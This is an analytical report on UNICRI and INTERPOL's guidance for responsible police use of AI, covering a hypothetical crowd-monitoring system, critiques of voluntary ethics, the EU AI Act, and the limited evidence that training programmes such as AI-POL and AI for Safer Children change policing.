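In UNICRI's *AI4Citizens Use Case Description and Analysis* (2026), the Centre's staff examined a system that scans footage from cameras in streets, squares and stations for trouble against the Toolkit's principles. Researchers at the University of Agder built the system as part of AI4Citizens, the Norwegian-funded research project. They do not plan to deploy it, so police use of it is hypothetical.

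The system has two parts. The first finds human figures in the video and covers each with a solid silhouette, leaving objects such as bags and weapons visible. The second looks for unusual behaviour in the masked video. If it finds any, it alerts an officer, who watches the masked footage and decides whether to send a patrol.

A city's police force that wants to use this system might give itself 40 points out of 72 for culture, 30 out of 84 for people and 25 out of 72 for processes. These hypothetical scores would put the force at Level 3 for culture and Level 2 for people and processes. The Toolkit advises forces at Level 2 to write a full ethics policy, consult the public and outside experts, and train all staff. Forces at that level typically test systems under controlled conditions first, so a limited trial would fit the Toolkit better than cameras across the city.

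In the workbook, the project team would then justify the system by arguing that officers get tired of watching screens and miss things, and that quicker alerts would bring quicker help. The team would also have to consider alternatives, such as more patrols.

Necessity is the hardest test for the crowd-monitoring system to meet. In the *Principles*, INTERPOL and UNICRI write that police should limit AI-enhanced surveillance to cases where there is "sufficient suspicion of criminal activity" and no less intrusive way to get similar information. The system is meant for routine use, so it would watch everyone who walks past. UNICRI acknowledges that routine monitoring can treat all people as potential offenders, but it asks for safeguards and does not apply the suspicion test. Masking people so that officers cannot see who they are may not remove the need for that test, because UNICRI points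 out that the masking is not anonymization in the legal sense. The software sometimes misses people, and a person's walk or wheelchair can still identify them. UNICRI also writes that merely collecting personal data interferes with privacy. By the Toolkit's own standards, the system seems to fail the necessity test unless the force limits it to places or occasions where it has grounds for suspicion.

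If the team went on to the risk questionnaire, its answers might look like this. All the numbers are illustrative because UNICRI didn't score the system, but the safeguards come from UNICRI's analysis.

| Risk | Illustrative score before | Safeguards | Illustrative score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms lead police to stop innocent people | 4 × 3 = 12 (high) | Officers review every alert and learn not to trust the system too readily | 2 × 3 = 6 (medium) |
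| The system intrudes on the privacy of passers-by | 5 × 3 = 15 (extreme) | The camera masks people itself, and the force deletes all footage | 5 × 2 = 10 (high) |
| Police watch or stop some groups more than others | 3 × 4 = 12 (high) | The force tests for bias locally and reviews where it puts cameras | 2 × 4 = 8 (high) |

False alarms start with a high score because the researchers made the system sensitive, preferring extra alerts to missed incidents. Officers can dismiss a mistaken alert, but people tend to defer to machines, so UNICRI stresses training. It also wants alerts in neutral language, because labelling an event as a crime would conflict with the presumption of innocence.

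If every version of the system interferes with privacy, as UNICRI holds, the privacy score cannot be low. Interference is then certain, so even the smallest possible impact gives a score of 5 × 1 = 5, a medium risk. Running both parts of the software inside the camera would still help protect privacy, because unmasked video would never have to travel to a central server. But if the force keeps no footage, officers cannot check an alert afterwards, and a court could not see what happened.

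UNICRI also found problems that a score could easily hide. The system's training data include shoplifting and theft, but UNICRI doubts that petty crimes such as theft are serious enough to justify this kind of surveillance. It wants tests to make sure the system does not flag them. In some countries the system might also flag same-sex couples or women's clothing, and UNICRI says it should not, even where these are illegal.

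None of the three illustrative risks is rated low, so under the Toolkit's rules the force should add safeguards, redesign the system or abandon it. But the manager could still tick "proceed", and the force would not have to tell anyone outside it.

### The objection to voluntary guidance

Critics of voluntary AI ethics argue that an organisation that assesses itself will usually pass, and that a UN-backed procedure may make tools that ought to be illegal seem respectable. These criticisms have mostly been about AI ethics in general, not the Toolkit. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, as did Beridze. In *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, Metzinger complained that the group had dropped its "red lines", the uses of AI it would rule out altogether, and called the result "ethics washing".

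Other critics want bans on particular tools. *The use of facial recognition technologies in the context of peaceful protest* describes calls by campaigners and academics for a total ban on police use of facial recognition at protests. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist, and for a ban on any that cannot comply with human rights law. The Toolkit has no list of banned tools. INTERPOL and UNICRI even describe how a station or airport could check every face against a list of wanted people, where the law allows it, and delete the faces that do not match.

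Police were already using AI, often in products not designed for police work, and they asked for guidance. INTERPOL and UNICRI cannot make law for their members, and UNICRI wrote at the launch that "national authorities retain full autonomy over their AI journey". The University of Tokyo also described the Toolkit as reference material for each country to adapt (University of Tokyo, 2023). INTERPOL and UNICRI's advice is spread across their documents and includes independent audits, public consultation and outside experts on the oversight committee. Cansu Canca, an ethicist who helped design the Toolkit, thinks it vital to train police to use AI ethically, according to Northeastern Global News' *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically*.

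This is a good reason to publish guidance, but a weaker defence of the form it takes. Even without the power to compel forces, INTERPOL and UNICRI could have named uses that no force should adopt, or asked forces to publish their completed questionnaires. One reason they did not may be that INTERPOL "embraces and encourages the use of AI in law enforcement work". The objection is strongest where police face little scrutiny, because a force without independent courts and a critical press to check it could complete the questionnaires and change nothing. Forces that do face such scrutiny may find the questionnaires useful for spotting problems early.

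### How the EU's AI Act differs

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the force of law. Since February 2025 it has banned some police uses of AI outright, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, police need approval from a judge or an independent authority, in advance unless the case is urgent.

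The Act allows other police tools but classes them as "high-risk". They include systems that assess the reliability of evidence or help to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data and keep technical records, and police forces will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the police systems on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

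The EU AI Act covers many of the same subjects as the Toolkit, including human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. The main difference is that public authorities can enforce the Act by investigating a system and ordering its withdrawal. However, the developers of most high-risk police systems, other than biometric ones, may certify for themselves that the systems meet the Act's requirements. Police register these systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

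The Act may not class the crowd-monitoring system as high-risk. The police tools it lists as high-risk mostly assess or identify individuals, whereas this system masks people and looks for unusual events. Data protection law would still apply, but the Toolkit's questions could go further than the Act's requirements for such a system. The questions may matter even more outside the EU, where the Act does not bind the police and where most of INTERPOL's 196 member countries are.

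## Is there evidence that the Centre's work changes policing?

The Centre and its partners have given AI training to several thousand police officers, but there is little public evidence that police forces work differently because of it. It is also unclear whether the public is better off, for example because police find abused children sooner or arrest fewer innocent people. Most of the available figures are counts of people who took a course or joined a website, and these figures come from organisations that run or support the projects.

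### Training with the Toolkit

Thousands of officers have trained with the Toolkit, according to Northeastern Global News. Cansu Canca, the ethicist who helped design it, also led a session for 60 police chiefs in the United States. Northeastern University employs Canca and runs the news site, so the count is not independent, and the article does not describe any change in how the officers worked afterwards.

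Canca says the training starts by asking a police force whether it needs AI. If the Toolkit works, some forces should answer no, or choose something simpler than they had planned. Outsiders would rarely hear of such decisions, because forces and companies tend to announce the purchases that go ahead. Forces also don't have to publish their completed questionnaires, so a force may have used the Toolkit well without any public record of it.

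### AI-POL in five countries

UNICRI and INTERPOL launched AI-POL in November 2024 to give police forces practical help with the Toolkit. The project was to include training, work with police leaders and pilot projects, according to the United Nations launch announcement (2024). The five participating countries are Brazil, India, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Oman, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *Opening Ceremony at the 5th Global Meeting on AI for Law Enforcement* (2026).

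The project's staff train senior officers, help forces assess their readiness for AI and advise them on writing a strategy. Two of the forces are also to try out ways of being more open with the public. UNICRI also plans two guides, one on generative AI and one on AI in counter-terrorism, according to its *AI-POL*.

The "Results" section of *AI-POL*, the project page of the funder, the EU Global Threats programme, lists targets, though some are written in the past tense. For example, it says that police leaders in all five forces have "developed the required capacity" to make informed decisions. The factsheet on the page dates from June 2025, and the first course for police leaders was not due to start until that November. Odhran McCarthy, a UNICRI official, gave the start date in *UNICRI* (2025), an interview with the Azerbaijani news agency Report, and described the course as "AI 101".

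AI-POL's work is easiest to follow in Nigeria. A second workshop for police leaders ended in Abuja on 3 June 2026, according to PRNigeria's *Nigeria Police Deepens AI Push to Modernise Law Enforcement* (2026). The force's spokesman said that participants had discussed real uses of AI and the problems of adopting it, and that speakers had urged them to take what they learned back to their commands. He also said that the fifth Global Meeting on AI for Law Enforcement had recognised Nigeria as a "priority partner" for an African pilot project on AI in policing. His account, in The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Police conduct AI workshop in Abuja*, gives no example of a policy, purchase or procedure that the force had changed. It is unreasonable to expect such changes within days of a workshop, but it will be fair to look for them in a year or two.

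The readiness assessments could help show whether the Centre's work changes policing. Each force could score itself at the start and again later, and UNICRI could check whether better scores went with real changes, such as a working oversight committee or a cancelled purchase. The scores alone would be weak evidence, because trained officers know which answers earn points. Training could also lower the scores of forces that answer honestly, since officers may learn how much their force lacks.

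### AI for Safer Children

The Centre and the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched AI for Safer Children in November 2020. Many police units that investigate online child abuse do not know that software for this work exists, or assume they cannot afford it. The project tries to solve this with free training and a members-only website, the Global Hub, which opened in July 2022.

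The Hub has a catalogue of AI tools, a learning centre and a way for officers to contact each other, according to UNICRI's *The AI for Safer Children Global Hub*. It is open to investigators, forensic experts and the officials who buy equipment. Applicants fill in a questionnaire, and UNICRI restricts access to "verified active law enforcement officers". Vetting makes sense because offenders would like to know how police search for them. But it makes it hard for researchers and journalists to see how the catalogue describes the tools, or whether it warns officers about the tools' errors.

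Membership has grown roughly twelvefold since the Hub's first months. The earliest figures are in *The AI for Safer Children Global Hub* by WeProtect Global Alliance, which campaigns against online child abuse and sits on the project's advisory board. UNICRI's *Regional training on AI and related technologies to law enforcement* gave newer figures in May 2026. The latest come from an official of the Emirati ministry at the UN crime congress in Abu Dhabi, as reported in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm's *الداخلية تستعرض تجربة الإمارات في توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي لحماية الأطفال* (2026).

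| Date | Members | Countries | AI tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Over 120 | 51 | 63 | WeProtect Global Alliance |
| May 2026 | Over 1,200 | 128 | Over 100 | UNICRI |
| October 2026 | Over 1,500 | 129 | Over 100 | Emarat Al Youm |

The ministry's official also said the project had trained more than 2,700 officers from 64 countries. This is a wide reach for a small office, but it may not be deep. The Hub has about a dozen members per country on average, and registration does not show whether an officer ever uses the site. At least a thousand of the trained officers do not seem to be members.

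Thirty officers from Madagascar and Mauritius attended a training course in Antananarivo, Madagascar, in May 2026, and more than 140 investigators from 15 other countries followed it online. If the total of 2,700 includes online participants, it combines people who had very different amounts of practice. Madagascar's police receive 10 to 20 reports of child abuse a day, and the same units also handle other cybercrime. The officers practised processing such reports and extracting information from files with simple AI techniques. They were also interested in hashing, which gives each file a short code so that software can recognise a known image without an officer looking at it again.

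These are plausible ways to save time and spare officers distress. Beridze told the participants that the goal was "impact", including faster work and more rescued children. At the end of a course, a participant from Benin was convinced that investigations would now be more efficient, but this was only a prediction. WeProtect acknowledges that the impact of such a project is hard to measure early on, and cites instead the networks that officers have formed and hackathons that produced resources for investigators.

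The closest thing to a documented result comes from Latin America. *UAE contributes to training officers involved in international operation* (2025), an Emirati state news agency story carried by Lokmat Times, reports that officers from ten countries who had received training took part in an operation against online child abuse that Argentina led in 15 countries. So at least some of the training reached officers who do this work, but that doesn't show the training helped them find more suspects or victims.

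UNICRI could test whether its training changes policing without denying anyone help. Countries in the network can ask for free training, but they cannot all have it at once. UNICRI could record how long units take to process a report and how many victims they identify, before and after each course, and compare the results with those of units still waiting. Victim counts would need careful interpretation because they also depend on how many reports arrive, and reports of AI-generated images have risen steeply. Forces may be reluctant to share such data, but processing times should be much less sensitive than case details.

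The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported that Emirati authorities have put critics and activists under surveillance, and that Amnesty International and other groups have accused the UAE of human rights abuses against its adversaries, including with the Pegasus phone spyware. These accusations are not about AI for Safer Children and are no reason to think that its training is bad. Still, a government with this record gains some standing from co-leading a UN project on the responsible use of AI by police. Software that searches seized phones can also be used for purposes other than child protection. In Antananarivo, Beridze said that police must use AI with respect for human rights, due process and privacy. That is a sensible standard for the officers who attended, but it does not resolve the concern about the UAE as a sponsor.

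The project is also close to the companies whose products it lists. The Centre and the ministry met more than 40 representatives of technology companies in February 2022, before the Hub opened, according to UNICRI's *Technology providers convene to share their views* (2022). Thorn, an American child-protection charity that develops detection software, sits on the advisory board and gave a presentation in Antananarivo. Some closeness is unavoidable, since developers know their tools best and many want to help. But officers new to AI also need to hear from people with nothing to sell, especially about which tools fail and how often.

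### The public survey

The Centre has studied what would make people accept AI in policing. UNICRI and INTERPOL ran a public survey from November 2022 to June 2023, and UNICRI published the results in 2024 as *Not Just Another Tool*. The Toolkit came out in June 2023, the month the survey ended, so the survey cannot measure its effect.

*Decoding Transparency* (2026), a later study by UNICRI and BI Norwegian Business School, summarises the main results. People who believed the police respect the law and individual rights were more likely to support police use of AI. Respondents were more comfortable with AI that analyses past events than with AI that makes predictions or informs decisions in real time. They were more willing to accept AI if there were safeguards, and they consistently said they lacked information about how their local police were using it.

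The survey can't show that police who add safeguards and explain themselves will win people's trust, and then their support for AI. Some people may approve of both the police and new technology because they trust institutions in general. People who have had bad experiences with officers may distrust both. Countries with strong courts may have both better safeguards and more public trust, without one causing the other. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but would not rule out any of these explanations.

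The answers about safeguards have a different weakness. Most people will agree that a powerful tool should have human oversight and clear laws, but this doesn't show whether they would notice a new safeguard in their own city or believe the police who announced it.

UNICRI cites a 2025 experiment in the Netherlands on predictive policing. It is better evidence about cause and effect than the survey, because researchers decided at random who received which information. People trusted the police more after learning that an independent outside body oversaw the algorithms. Telling them about legal safeguards made no meaningful difference, and neither did telling them about both the safeguards and the oversight. This suggests that independent oversight may reassure people more than a list of rules does. But the result for the combined information is odd, because one would expect the oversight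 to help there too, so the experiment needs repeating before police rely on it.

### What 52 experts thought

For *Decoding Transparency*, UNICRI held 48 interviews with 52 experts from police forces, universities, civil society, government and business in five regions. Of these experts, 24 came from one region and only one came from another. UNICRI and BI also reviewed earlier research, and BI ran a dozen experiments that it is publishing separately.

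The experts, including those from the police, were mostly pessimistic about how open police forces are. They described a culture in which officers treat information as confidential by default, and police experts said forces usually reveal an AI system only once it is in place. By then the public can object but can no longer take part in the decision. Forces have good reasons to protect a current investigation, but experts thought they cited "operational secrecy" far too often. One police expert said forces could make most of their work public without harm.

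Some police experts feared that criminals could use disclosed technical details to evade a system, and one thought that even a list of a force's AI tools would reveal what the force lacked. An expert from the security sector replied that criminals often find weaknesses anyway, and that openness brings useful criticism from outside.

Some companies add to the secrecy by insisting on contracts that stop police from discussing a product, or by withholding technical details from the police themselves. Many forces also have no communications staff who understand AI, and some fear a public backlash. Freedom of information laws are of limited help because police often give meagre answers.

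These interviews are useful evidence about the obstacles, partly because police experts were criticising their own profession. They also suggest that the Toolkit, which lists transparency among its requirements, has not yet changed the general culture of policing. But they don't show whether the Toolkit works, since the experts' forces may never have used it.

To address these obstacles, UNICRI advises police to consult people before deciding to adopt a system, write disclosure into contracts with companies, admit mistakes, and explain why they are keeping something secret. *Transparency in action*, UNICRI's short version for police, adds that they should disclose more about systems that pose a greater risk to human rights. People accused of a crime after an investigation that relied on AI should receive substantial information about it.

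Much of this would be worth doing even if it had no effect on trust, because a defendant cannot challenge evidence from a system that nobody has mentioned. The advice on winning people over is weaker. UNICRI tells police to "tell positive, truthful stories" about AI and to be frank about its risks, but a busy press office may find the first instruction easier to follow. A force could then gain trust it doesn't deserve. UNICRI warns that openness can reduce trust when it exposes real faults, but that loss of trust would show that openness was working.

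Interviews can show what experienced people believe will work, but those beliefs still need to be tested. AI-POL's two pilot projects on public trust could provide a test if the police forces measure people's views beforehand and compare them with views in places without a pilot. The forces would also need to ask whether people can name the AI their police use and know how to complain about it, since good publicity could raise trust by itself.
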